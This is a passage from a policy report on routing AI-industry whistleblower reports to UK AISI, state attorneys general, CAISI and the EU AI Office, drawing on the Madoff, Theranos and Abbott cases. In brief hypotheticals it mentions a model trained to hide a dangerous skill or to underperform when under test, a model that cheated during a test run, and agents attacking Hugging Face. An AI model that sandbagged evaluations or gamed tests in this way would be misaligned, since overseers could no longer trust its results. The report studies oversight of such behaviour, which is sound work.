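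UK AISI's formal position is weaker. Its staff are civil servants, and their department also promotes the AI industry. In February 2025, on the day it renamed the institute, the department announced a partnership with Anthropic. That July it signed a partnership with OpenAI that included exploring investment in British data centres. The department's secretary of state may have to consider a warning about a developer while asking that developer to invest.

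Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research organisation AI Now Institute, responded to the new name by arguing that safety evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships". Her main concern was the renamed institute's work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. She feared that superficial testing would clear AI systems for military use before they were ready.

Close ties to government also have advantages. UK AISI's chief technology officer advises the prime minister, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. People with those connections can get a warning read, but they also have to work with ministers who may not want to hear it.

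#### How a complaint could cost UK AISI its access

Suppose an engineer tells UK AISI that their company trained a model to hide a dangerous skill before submitting it for testing. If the institute asks the company about this, the company may deny it and have its lawyers review everything staff share with the testers. The company might then send its next model a week before release instead of a month, with safeguards switched on. It would break no law by doing so and would not have to give a reason.

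UK AISI's staff might sincerely decide that keeping access to test the next five models will protect more people than pursuing one uncertain complaint, and drop the complaint. This conflict of interest is harder to prevent than bribery because it doesn't require anyone to be corrupt, and the staff's reasoning will sometimes be right.

The engineer's report would also be awkward for the institute. If the report were true, the institute would have been fooled, and ministers might already have relied on its earlier results.

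Companies would also lose something by cutting UK AISI off altogether. They cite its tests as evidence that they take care, and ministers and the press would ask questions. A developer that wanted to punish the institute would be more likely to delay access or answer fewer questions, which outsiders would find very hard to detect.

Developers that cooperate could also feel that doing so puts them at a disadvantage. A Just Security author writes that UK AISI's published work covered only American systems until 2026, and complains that the international AI policy community has given China "a free pass". If cooperation also made it easier for employees to complain, some developers would see another reason not to cooperate.

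#### Separating reports from testing

American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s by letting pilots and other aviation workers report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. NASA removes identifying details before passing safety information to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration.

Britain could give employees' reports to a small office outside UK AISI, and preferably outside its department. That office would keep the employee's name to itself and send UK AISI's testers a technical question, such as whether a given model performs worse when it appears to be under test. Staff who negotiate access with companies would not see the report. If someone had to confront the company, that office would do it.

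The office should also record what happened to each report and tell someone outside the department, such as a parliamentary committee, how many reports the testers have left unresolved. Otherwise UK AISI could still protect its access by putting off the test indefinitely.

This arrangement adds a step when a model may be days from release, and an office without engineers could ask the wrong question. The test alone might also reveal to the company who had complained. A legal right for UK AISI to test models would address the conflict more directly, since a developer could no longer reduce access in retaliation, but only Parliament can create one.

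### State attorneys general

A president cannot dismiss a state attorney general, and a governor cannot dismiss an elected one. An attorney general can therefore pursue a company that the White House favours, as Rob Bonta did when he sued OpenAI. Attorneys general often belong to a different party from the president or their governor.

Attorneys general are not completely separate from governors, because some governors normally appoint the attorney general and others appoint a replacement when an elected one leaves early. Gavin Newsom first appointed Bonta in 2021, for example, and in 2025 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, chose his own former chief of staff, James Uthmeier. An employee should find out how the attorney general got the job before assuming that the office is independent of the governor.

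#### Campaign money and ambition

Companies under investigation can donate to an attorney general's campaign, or to the party associations that help elect attorneys general. In 2014 the New York Times described how donors can use their access to attorneys general. More than 30 states were investigating the maker of the drink 5-Hour Energy over its advertising. A lawyer for the company approached Missouri's attorney general, Chris Koster, at a gathering that included party fundraisers. Her firm had given thousands of dollars to his campaigns. Koster said he hadn't known about the investigation, and by the end of the weekend he had ordered his staff to withdraw from it.

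Other states carried on, and Washington's attorney general sued and won a judgment of about $4.3 million in 2017. A company would have to win over many attorneys general to stop every investigation, whereas one White House instruction could stop CAISI's. An employee who fears that one office will drop a report can send it to another, though their legal protection may depend on which state they choose.

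AI companies and investors now have large political funds. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter regulation. Meta set up a committee to spend on state elections in California. Such committees can affect an attorney general without giving them anything, by spending money to support an opponent.

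Voters give attorneys general a reason to resist pressure from AI companies. Tom's Hardware cites a poll in which 79 per cent of Americans considered AI safety more important than having the most advanced models. Suing an AI company could therefore win an attorney general more votes than the company's money could take away.

Ambition has a similar effect. Jerry Brown went from attorney general of California to governor, and Kamala Harris went to the Senate and then the vice-presidency. Suing or prosecuting a famous defendant helps that kind of career, which gives an attorney general a reason to act energetically over an attack that has been in the news for months. There is much less career incentive to assign scarce experts to an obscure warning, because it may turn out to be wrong, and voters will not see a disaster that was prevented.

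New York's attorney general, Letitia James, appealed to AI workers about seven weeks before New York and California held elections on 3 November 2026. Bonta opened his formal investigation of OpenAI before California's election and sued 13 days after it. The July attack explains the investigation well enough without the election, and Bonta could have won more publicity by suing in October.

An attorney general's office may also have a small financial interest in seeking penalties rather than persuading a company to fix a danger quietly. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, penalties that the state wins help pay for consumer protection work. These penalties are probably too low for this interest to affect a case against OpenAI.

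#### California's stake in the AI industry

AI companies bring California a great deal of money. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90 per cent of the US total. Half of the $366 billion was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to budget projections, the funding is helping to turn a deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus.

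Bonta's department depends on the same state budget. A developer that moved to Texas would take jobs with it, and other politicians would blame Bonta, even though he does not set taxes or recruit companies. Attorneys general in states without a large AI industry face less of this pressure. Alabama's attorney general, for example, could subpoena OpenAI without endangering much of the state's tax revenue.

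#### The 2025 agreement with OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit controlled its commercial business. In 2025 the company wanted to restructure so that investors could hold ordinary shares in the business. It needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, because the nonprofit was registered in Delaware and had charitable assets in California.

On 28 October 2025, California Attorney General Bonta announced the result of a year-and-a-half investigation. According to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he had secured concessions that charitable assets would be used for their intended purpose and that "safety will be prioritized". OpenAI also promised to stay in California.

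Under the safety terms that OpenAI accepted from the two states, the nonprofit keeps a safety committee that can halt a model's release, and the company's directors must put its mission ahead of investors' returns on safety questions. An employee who sees managers overrule that committee could cite a specific promise.

The promise to stay in California, by contrast, protects the state's economy but does little to protect charitable assets or make a model safer. Its inclusion in the deal shows that the attorney general's office was bargaining for the state's economic interests while policing a charity. There is no public evidence that Bonta gave up a safety condition to get it. The promise may have made him more independent in one respect, since a company that has agreed to stay cannot so easily threaten to leave when he sues it.

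The agreement also gave Bonta a personal stake in OpenAI's conduct. A report that the safety committee was powerless would suggest he had settled for too little. An official in that position may be tempted to treat the report as a minor compliance problem.

Bonta seems to have resisted that temptation. When he announced his lawsuit a year later, he blamed the Hugging Face attack on an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". That statement is hard to reconcile with the assurance he gave in 2025. But he made it only after a public disaster, when defending the agreement would have been difficult. It is still unknown how he would treat a private report that the agreement was failing.

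### The EU AI Office

The AI Office depends less on companies' goodwill than CAISI or UK AISI does, because it can demand documents and access to models. A developer that retaliated by withholding a model would risk a fine. But the office is more exposed to politics, because it is part of the European Commission, which also negotiates trade deals and tries to build up a European AI industry.

One commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, is responsible for both enforcing the AI Act and promoting European technology. The AI Office both supervises models and supports AI research and adoption. The commissioners normally take important decisions together, so those responsible for trade or industry can object to a fine.

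#### Pressure from Washington

American officials tried to influence the AI Office's work before it had any power to impose fines. In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the draft code of practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. On 25 August Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

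A competition case the following week showed how such threats can affect a decision. The Commission had been expected to announce a fine against Google over its advertising technology at the start of September, but did not. Reuters reported that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had objected. The Commission announced the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, on 5 September, and Trump threatened a trade investigation in response.

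Trade officials could therefore delay the fine but not stop it. The delay of a few days mattered little because the dispute was over years of past conduct. But if an employee has warned that a dangerous model will go on sale on Friday, the same delay could make the warning useless.

The US government has since pressured individuals and other companies too. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office threatened to retaliate against European service companies and named the French AI developer Mistral among them. The State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had overseen the EU's digital rules, from entering the United States. Officials who sign decisions against American developers now have to consider that they might be barred too.

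None of this proves that the Commission has held back an AI case. It has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, and the lack of a fine so far has simpler explanations, such as the office's small staff.

#### Pressure from European industry

European companies have also lobbied. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause important parts of the AI Act for two years. The Commission refused at first, but that November it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in recruitment. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models still took effect in August 2026.

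A report about a European developer could meet different resistance than one about an American developer. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed strict rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect companies such as Mistral. EU law forbids commissioners to take instructions from governments, but governments nominate the commissioners and can express displeasure without giving an instruction.

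The AI Office also has a reputation to protect. It organised the drafting of the code of practice, which the Commission endorsed as an adequate way to comply with the act. If an insider showed that a company had followed the code and still released a dangerous model, the office would have to admit that its guidance was not good enough. It would probably find it easier to act against a company that had ignored the code.

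An employee who thinks the office has shelved a report for political reasons can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies. The Ombudsman can inspect the Commission's files and criticise it publicly, but cannot order it to investigate a developer. Only EU citizens and people or organisations based in the EU have a right to complain, which excludes most employees in San Francisco.

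## What happens when a report reaches an office that cannot evaluate it?

An office might do nothing with a report because of political pressure, but a more ordinary reason is that nobody there can tell whether the report is true. In the earlier example, an employee says that a company's testers cut a simulated cyberattack short. If nobody in the office has ever run a model evaluation, that report can fail in at least five ways.

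### Five ways to fail

Staff can shelve the report without anyone deciding to reject it. An official who can't judge whether it matters leaves it for a busy colleague who might know. The employee who sent it gets an acknowledgement and then hears nothing. A serious confidential investigation would look the same to the employee, who doesn't know whether to wait or try another office.

Lawyers may treat the report as a lesser complaint that they know how to handle, such as a failure to publish a test report on time. The employee hears that the office has opened a case and feels reassured, perhaps for months, until an investigator asks about filing dates rather than the risk.

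The office can refer the report elsewhere, as California's attorney general is supposed to do with many hotline calls. Each transfer takes time and adds readers who have made no promises to the employee. The employee may first learn of a transfer from an agency they never contacted or, much worse, from a manager's question.

Officials can also ask the company for an explanation. The company might reply that the longer run was unreliable because the model had cheated. Officials who can't read the log have no good way to check that answer. The employee may see the inquiry as progress, because managers have started asking about the test. Then the office closes the file, and the company can tell customers that the government looked into the matter and found nothing.

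Finally, the office can act on a report that is wrong. If the model cheated during the longer run, an attorney general who accuses the company of hiding a dangerous capability will harm the company for no reason and make the next warning harder to believe. Once the company's experts explain the mistake, the employee's legal protection may depend on showing that they reasonably believed the report.

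### The SEC and Bernard Madoff

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones. He claimed to earn remarkably steady returns by trading shares and options. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, received warnings about his business for 16 years before he confessed in December 2008.

The SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people to find out why the agency had missed Madoff's fraud. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, Kotz (2009) counted six substantive complaints that gave the agency enough warning signs to question whether Madoff was trading at all. The SEC carried out two investigations and three examinations of his advisory business, but its staff did not verify his trades through an independent third party in any of them.

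Harry Markopolos, an investment analyst, sent the most detailed complaint, in versions dated May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. The last, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". One of the signs was that Madoff claimed to trade an unrealistic volume of options. In April 2004, SEC examiners found emails from another firm explaining step by step that the options exchanges did not have enough volume for Madoff's supposed trades, and that it was inconceivable that he had found someone to take the other side privately.

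The 2005 version went to relatively inexperienced enforcement staff, who did not appreciate the significance of the analysis and doubted it almost immediately. They spent most of their investigation on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether his investors had received adequate disclosures. These were real legal questions, but much smaller than whether he was stealing the money. The examinations of 2004 and 2005 had also been too narrow, concentrating on front-running, or trading ahead of customers' orders. At the hearing published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure to Identify* (2010), the committee's chairman said that supervisors had told their offices to look only for types of fraud they understood.

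When the staff caught Madoff in contradictions, they often asked him to explain and accepted his answers. In 1992 they wanted records held by the Depository Trust Company, an independent body, but got them from Madoff instead. In one of the later examinations, staff drafted a request for independent trading data but never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review. In the other, a financial institution that Madoff said cleared his trades replied that his account had shown no activity in the period. The official who received the reply did not follow up on it, and the examiners testified that they had never seen it.

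#### Which skill was missing?

Markopolos blamed the lack of financial expertise. In testimony quoted in *SEC incompetence and secrecy over Madoff enrages Congress*, he said that a team of lawyers sent to look at derivatives, the class of contracts that includes options, "won't find a fraud". The SEC's later *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations* supports him, reporting that the examiners failed to understand how Madoff executed, cleared and settled his supposed trades.

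The decisive check, however, needed very little mathematics. The staff had to ask somebody other than Madoff whether the trades existed, and some of the answers they did get were easy to understand. An expert would have understood why a reply showing no trades was alarming. Private firms with no power to demand documents noticed the same warning signs and concluded that investing with Madoff was unwise.

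A more independent SEC would probably have missed Bernard Madoff's fraud too. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that any connection with the Madoff family had influenced the staff's work.

Markopolos could see little of this from outside. In an email he later forwarded to Kotz, he wrote that he had made his submission in Boston three times and that Boston had sent it to New York each time (Markopolos, 2009, *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York*). But the inspector general found that Boston had not referred the first submission. During the last investigation, the staff also turned down his offers of more evidence.

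The SEC's failed inquiries also did harm, because Madoff reassured some hesitant investors by telling them that the agency had examined his business. An AI company could cite a closed inquiry in the same way.

Kotz was considering several remedies when he testified. Someone experienced in the subject would have to read a tip before staff could drop it. The agency would record who dropped it and why, and staff would interview the source of any complaint that looked credible. An attorney general's office could adopt all three remedies if it had one good technical reader.

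### Theranos

Theranos, a Californian company, claimed that it could run many blood tests on a few drops from a finger. In September 2015 Erika Cheung, who had worked in its laboratory, complained to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates clinical laboratories. In its letter, published as *Proposed Sanctions*, CMS called its inspection a "recertification and complaint survey", so the complaint was one reason for the inspection, but the laboratory's certificate was also up for renewal.

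Inspectors finished their on-site work on 20 November, about two months after Cheung wrote, and completed the survey on 23 December. They found the laboratory had kept testing patients despite erratic quality-control results. In one six-month period, 81 patients received haematology results without adequate quality control, according to Fortune (2016).

The Scientist's *Theranos in Hot Water with CMS* reports that in January 2016 CMS warned Theranos that some conditions in the laboratory put patients in "immediate jeopardy" and gave it ten days to respond. The company asked for more time and replied on 12 February. CMS rejected the reply in a letter of 18 March, quoted in Dark Daily (2016), because the company had not provided acceptable evidence that it had corrected the problems. Asking the accused company for an answer was useful here because CMS had people who could tell that the answer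 was inadequate.

On 7 July, CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate, stopped its Medicare and Medicaid payments, and imposed a penalty of $10,000 a day until the company corrected every deficiency, according to The National Law Review's *Disruptor Meets Regulator and Regulator Wins*. It also barred the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, from owning or running a laboratory for at least two years (KQED's *Theranos Lab License Yanked, Elizabeth Holmes Suspended*). In a later settlement, CMS agreed not to revoke the certificates and reduced the penalty to $30,000, and Theranos said it would not own or operate a laboratory for two years, The Scientist reports.

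About ten months passed between the complaint and the sanctions, which is quick for an enforcement case. The Wall Street Journal's first investigation of Theranos probably helped. It came out in October 2015, while the inspection was still under way, and gave CMS another reason to be thorough.

The inspectors also had an easier question to answer than the public, which was asking whether the company's new technology could ever work. Federal rules already required laboratories to run quality controls and act on the results, so the inspectors could compare the laboratory's records with those rules.

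A successful inspection may not settle everything an insider alleges. In a statement reproduced in KQED's *Government Says Theranos Lab Problems Pose Immediate Jeopardy to Patients*, Theranos pointed out that CMS had issued no findings on several allegations in the press, including one that an employee had complained to CMS about deleted quality-control data. The company had an obvious interest in presenting this as exoneration, but the lack of a finding does not necessarily mean that inspectors rejected the allegation. An employee in Cheung's position could see the laboratory lose its certificate without learning what the inspectors thought of each claim.

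### Abbott's infant-formula plant

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) employs people who understand contaminated food and regularly inspected infant-formula plants, but it was still slow to respond to an insider at Abbott Laboratories' plant in Sturgis, Michigan. *The Food and Drug Administration's Inspection and Recall Process Should Be Improved* (2024), a report by the inspector general of the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), examines the delay.

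The whistleblower's lawyer sent a first complaint to the Labor Department on 16 February 2021, and the department forwarded it three days later to an FDA inbox for whistleblowers. A national complaint coordinator was supposed to monitor that inbox, but the post was vacant from January 2020 to July 2021. Someone covering the coordinator's duties archived the email by mistake, and FDA inspectors visited the plant in September 2021 without knowing about the allegations. The FDA did not find the email until June 2022, more than 15 months after it was forwarded, following a press inquiry.

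The referral could also have revealed the whistleblower's identity to the FDA. When an employee files a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department under the food-safety law, federal regulations require the department to give the FDA an unredacted copy, even if the employee only wanted help with the retaliation.

In October 2021 the lawyer tried again, sending copies by courier to seven FDA officials, including the acting commissioner, and emailing several staff. District staff acknowledged the email on 21 October but had no procedure for passing such a complaint to senior leaders. The paper copies never reached those leaders, which the FDA attributed to staffing problems in its mailroom during the pandemic. The acting commissioner did not receive the complaint until 14 February 2022.

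Staff below that level were planning an inspection, but slowly. Scheduling conflicts delayed an interview with the whistleblower in December. The HHS Office of Inspector General saw no reason the FDA could not have inspected the plant before the interview. On 30 December the FDA called Abbott to announce a visit, learned of a COVID-19 outbreak at the plant, and postponed. Inspectors began work on 31 January 2022, 102 days after the complaint arrived. During those months, the FDA received two complaints about infants who had consumed formula from the plant, one about an illness and one about a death, according to CBS News' *FDA "inadvertently archived" complaint about Abbott infant formula plant, audit says*.

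Once its inspectors arrived, the FDA had the expertise to get results quickly. Within a week, samples from the plant gave a first indication of *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that can kill young infants. The laboratory confirmed it on 14 and 15 February, and Abbott began a recall on 17 February, 17 days after the inspection began.

How much harm the delay did is uncertain. The inspectors found the bacteria in areas that did not touch the product. The FDA never directly linked an illness or death to the plant, because it either had no bacterial sample from the infant or found that the genetic sequences did not match. Closing the plant contributed to a national shortage, since Abbott had about 40 per cent of the US formula market and the plant made about 40 per cent of Abbott's supply. An official might reasonably hesitate to risk a shortage on one person's word, but caution does not explain the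 mistakenly archived email or the undelivered parcel.

The whistleblower received no response from the FDA to the first complaint. The FDA acknowledged the second within days, but for weeks afterward the whistleblower could not have told whether the official handling it was being slow or careful.

The FDA accepted all nine recommendations from the HHS Office of Inspector General, which now lists eight as closed. For example, the FDA has trained other staff to cover the coordinator's duties, although the inspector general did not close that recommendation until April 2025, four years after the lost email. The remaining recommendation concerns procedures for using the FDA's own power to order a recall of infant formula.

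### How far do these cases apply to AI?

The SEC had Markopolos's analysis for years but lacked staff who could understand it. At the FDA, an allegation that the agency's scientists could have checked sat in an archive. A true report can fail for either reason. Attorneys general are closer to the SEC's position, since California's has a hotline but very few technologists. UK AISI's risk is more like the FDA's, because its testers could understand a warning but it has no published channel to make sure one reaches them.

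Dividing responsibility between offices can also keep them from using their expertise. In 2004 and 2005, two SEC offices examined Madoff at the same time, and one team learned about the other from Madoff himself. California splits AI reports between its attorney general and its Office of Emergency Services, and the Institute for Law & AI recommends that the two work closely to understand emerging threats and spot possible violations.

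The comparison with Theranos is the weakest, because AI has few settled rules of the kind CMS's inspectors relied on. Those inspectors could check whether a laboratory had acted on a failed quality control, but competent evaluators may disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous. AI regulators can get closest to CMS's position when a company has promised to run a particular test, because an inspector can check whether it did so without first settling how dangerous the model is.

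Evidence is also harder to get. Madoff's trades, if they had existed, would have left records at exchanges and clearing houses that he did not control. The FDA could take its own samples from Abbott's plant. But the best evidence about an unreleased model may be the model itself and the logs on the company's servers. Outsiders sometimes have records. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the attack by OpenAI's agents, and a cloud provider might be able to confirm how long a test ran, though not what the model did in it. For many internal test results, no outsider has any evidence, so an office that cannot compel access must rely on the company.

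All three cases are also famous because the insider or analyst was largely right. A mistaken tip that an agency sensibly dropped would not lead to a 450-page investigation. We therefore can't tell from these cases how often true warnings fail, or how often officials act on false ones. An office that learned only from the Madoff case might investigate every alarming report about AI, and with a handful of technical staff it would soon have no time for the reports that deserve attention.

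An office may have less time for caution with an AI report than these histories suggest. The SEC had 16 years in which any competent inquiry could have ended the fraud. A company can release a model within days of an employee's warning, and if it publishes the weights it cannot recall them. Even a 17-day delay, like the one between the FDA's arrival and Abbott's recall, could be too long.

It is hard to tell whether an AI disclosure has already failed in one of these ways, because the recipients publish so little about what they receive. The outcome is unclear in one public case. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, said he had found a way around the safeguards on an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft used in its own products. He wrote to Washington State's attorney general and members of Congress in January 2024, and to the Federal Trade Commission in March. The commission confirmed that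 it had his letter but declined to comment further. Within days of a CNBC report on his warning, Microsoft began blocking some of the prompts he had complained about. Officials may have examined the tool privately, but the only government response Jones could see was a confirmation of receipt.

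## Which recipient suits which report?

The best recipient depends mainly on whether the company has broken a rule and whether the evidence is safe to send. In each of the three invented reports below, the person works in San Francisco for a large developer, as defined in SB 53, and colleagues in London and Dublin have the same evidence.

### A test that nobody ran

A company states in its published safety framework that staff spent two days testing whether a new model could carry out cyberattacks on its own. An engineer who manages the company's computing cluster has job records that show no such test.

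The engineer should go to California's attorney general. The office's lawyers can compare a public statement with a job record without knowing much about AI, and they can subpoena the company's copy of that record. If nobody ran the test, the office can seek a penalty under SB 53 or bring a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. The records may contain trade secrets but nothing dangerous. Because the engineer suspects a violation, federal trade-secret immunity should cover a confidential report. The office can also pursue a company that the White House favours.

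There could be an innocent explanation. The company may have run the test on another cluster, or paid an outside evaluator to do it. If the engineer has ruled these out and explains how, the company will find the report much harder to dismiss.

The engineer does not work on safety, but section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a suspected breach. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) points to SB 497, a California law that presumes retaliation if the employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. The employer can still try to prove it had another reason. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, so a large developer has more to fear from the engineer's own lawsuit.

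Section 1102.5 would also protect a report to CAISI. But CAISI's testers could only find out what the model can do, and the breach doesn't depend on that.

The London colleague is worse off because no British regulator enforces the company's framework. British whistleblowing law covers breaches of foreign law, but California's attorney general is not a prescribed person, so the colleague would normally have to tell a manager first. The Dublin colleague can use the EU AI Office's whistleblower tool. Skipping the test may breach the AI Act's duty to evaluate the most advanced models, and the Commission can demand the records and fine the company.

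### A dangerous model and no broken rule

A safety researcher finds that an unreleased model can disable the treatment systems of a simulated city water supply without human help. The company has followed its framework and described the result accurately. It plans to release the model in ten days.

No American recipient passes all four tests. The attorney general's office has few people who can judge the finding and no clear mandate to act on it. CAISI can test the model if the company gives it access, but it cannot delay the release, and the White House can redirect its work. The report is safe to send if the researcher leaves out the attack code.

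The researcher's best option is to send the report to the attorney general and ask the office to forward it to CAISI. That avoids any doubt about whether CAISI counts as "a federal authority". The attorney general can consider a nuisance claim and tell the company to preserve its records, while CAISI can test the model and alert the agencies that protect water systems. The report should give the release date in its first line.

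The researcher should also explain why the harm would reach SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk, because protection depends on it. Someone who expects 30 casualties could be right about the danger and still lose a retaliation claim. Ganz and Koch also warn that employees on work visas can lose their visa if they lose their job, which makes it harder to stay in the country and fight the case.

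A colleague on the billing team would have no legal protection in California for reporting the same test result. That person should first speak to a lawyer or use Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders put questions to independent experts anonymously and without revealing confidential information. The pending federal bill would help because, as the AI Whistleblower Initiative notes, it covers substantial dangers to public safety.

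In London, the researcher's colleague should tell a manager and then UK AISI, whose staff are best able to judge the finding. In Dublin, the colleague should use the AI Office's tool and argue that the company has failed to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission could then require the company to reduce it.

### Evidence that is dangerous to send

Another safety researcher has a log in which a model gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent. The same folder contains a classified assessment of the model, which a federal agency shared with the company. The researcher is tempted to send the whole folder to whoever seems most likely to stop the release.

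Nobody should receive the whole folder. The researcher can send the attorney general a description of the test, without the log or any mention of the classified assessment. The attorney general's office could then subpoena the log.

CAISI is a better recipient for the log itself, but the researcher should first ask how to send it securely and whether staff could reproduce the answer without it. If the assessment matters to the warning, the researcher should request a cleared contact from the inspector general of the agency that wrote the assessment.

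Unless the instructions were already public, this researcher has a good claim to protection under SB 53 even if the company has broken no law.

The London colleague can describe the log to UK AISI after telling a manager, and should ask the department responsible for any British secrets how to report them. The Dublin colleague can describe the log, but not the classified assessment, through the AI Office's anonymous inbox. The European Commission says the office has documented internal procedures for protecting whistleblowers' identities.

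The table assumes that the California employee chooses between the two American recipients, the London employee considers UK AISI, and the Dublin employee considers the EU AI Office.

| Report | California attorney general | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test that nobody ran | Best choice: can get the records and sue | Can test the model, but cannot penalise the company | Cannot enforce the framework | Best choice: can demand the records, and the Commission can fine |
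| A dangerous capability, no known breach | Report here first and ask for it to go to CAISI | Can test with access; protection is probable but less certain | Best able to judge; tell a manager first | Can evaluate the model; name the duty the company neglected |
| Hazardous evidence | Send a description only | Ask for a secure route, or let staff reproduce the result | Ask for a secure route after telling a manager | Send a description through the inbox |
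| Classified evidence | Do not send | Ask for a cleared contact | Ask the department responsible for the secret | Do not upload |

### Why the weakest step matters most

A report succeeds only if somebody recognises that it is true and somebody then acts on it. An office that is very good at one of these and poor at the other will fail most of the time, as a simple calculation with invented percentages shows.

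Suppose an attorney general recognises 30 per cent of true reports and acts on 80 per cent of those. The office then acts on 24 per cent of all true reports (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24). If an institute recognises 90 per cent but gets action on only 20 per cent of those, it gets action on 18 per cent of all true reports.

Now suppose the institute assesses the reports and the attorney general acts on them. Some reports will get lost between the two, so assume the handover works 80 per cent of the time. The two offices would then succeed with about 58 per cent of reports (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576). With a perfect handover they would succeed with 72 per cent, so they do better than the 24 per cent the attorney general achieves alone whenever the handover works more than a third of the time.

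The same numbers suggest that money for the attorney general's office would be better spent on recognising more reports than on acting on more of those it already recognises. Acting on every recognised report would raise the office's success rate only from 24 to 30 per cent, while recognising twice as many would double it to 48 per cent. For the institute, doubling the chance of action would raise the success rate far more than perfecting its tests.

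The calculation probably overstates the benefit of the partnership, because the reports that only an institute can recognise are often about lawful dangers, which give an attorney general fewer grounds to act. Suppose that, of every 100 reports, the attorney general's office would recognise 30 on its own and the institute adds another 60. If the office acts on 80 per cent of the first group but only 40 per cent of the second, and the handover is as reliable as before, the two offices succeed with about 38 per cent of reports. That is still better than the 24 per cent the office would achieve alone, but the partnership is now worthwhile only if the handover works more than half the time.

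The calculation also leaves out false reports. An institute that recognises true warnings more often should also be better at rejecting mistaken ones, which would keep the attorney general from filing some lawsuits based on them.

### Technologists in attorneys general's offices

California has started to hire technical staff. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported in November 2025 that Bonta had recently announced plans for an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Three months later he said the office was "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Neither account gives the number of technologists.

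The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' estimates for SB 69, the stalled bill for an AI team in the attorney general's office, average $250,000 a year per position, including outside consultants. At that average, four technologists would cost $1 million a year. They could be good generalists who know when to consult a chemist, rather than expensive specialists in every danger, because Ganz and Koch ask only that an office have technical expertise or "ready access" to it.

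The main objection is that the state would struggle to hire and keep engineers. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, more than twice the $250,000 that would have to cover a state employee's salary and all other costs. Some people would accept lower pay for the work, but a developer could hire them away soon after they had learned the job.

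Funding for the attorney general's investigations is also uncertain. The office can draw on a fund of penalties from consumer cases, but the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026) projected that the fund's balance would fall from $216 million in 2024–25 to $1.9 million in 2026–27. The fund had lent $280 million to the state's general budget, with repayment scheduled for around 2027–28. The California Assembly Budget Committee (2026) reports that in April the state's Legislative Analyst, writing about the cost of firearms regulation, warned that deficits left "no capacity for new ongoing commitments". Tax revenue linked to AI may have eased that problem since then.

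Even well-paid technologists could not test a model unless the company or a court gave them one. In the invented example, the attorney general would have to recognise 72 per cent of true reports without help to match the two offices' joint success rate of 58 per cent. Four people could plausibly handle reports like the one about the missing test, but they would still need an institute for the water-supply report.

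### An agreement between an institute and an attorney general

California's attorney general could sign an agreement with CAISI for help assessing reports. The agreement would name a contact on each side, set out how to send evidence, and give CAISI a few days to answer a narrow question, such as whether the claimed result is plausible and how to check it. CAISI would promise not to contact the developer without the attorney general's consent. The attorney general would keep the original report and remain responsible for it, so the employee would still have someone to turn to if the handover failed.

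The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, has a similar arrangement with the Labor Department. The Labor Department investigates nuclear workers' retaliation complaints. NRC staff help the department's investigators get into nuclear sites and obtain any security clearances they need, according to the NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024). CAISI could help cleared state investigators in the same way when a report involves secret material.

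Two evaluators working full-time on these requests, at a hypothetical $200,000 a year each, would cost CAISI $400,000 a year, or 4 per cent of its $10 million budget, before any computing costs.

The serious objection is political. CAISI is part of an administration that wants to restrict state AI laws, and the White House could forbid the agreement or end it as soon as a report named a company it favoured. Developers that gave CAISI a model for national security tests might also refuse to let it use that model to help a state build a case.

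Congress could make the arrangement harder to cancel by requiring CAISI to assess reports that states refer to it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the discussion draft from June, dealt with CAISI and whistleblower protections in neighbouring parts, and a successor bill could include this requirement.

Until then, California could make similar agreements with a university or a federally funded laboratory. UK AISI would be harder to use, because SB 53's provisions on sharing employees' reports do not mention foreign bodies.

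### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review boards

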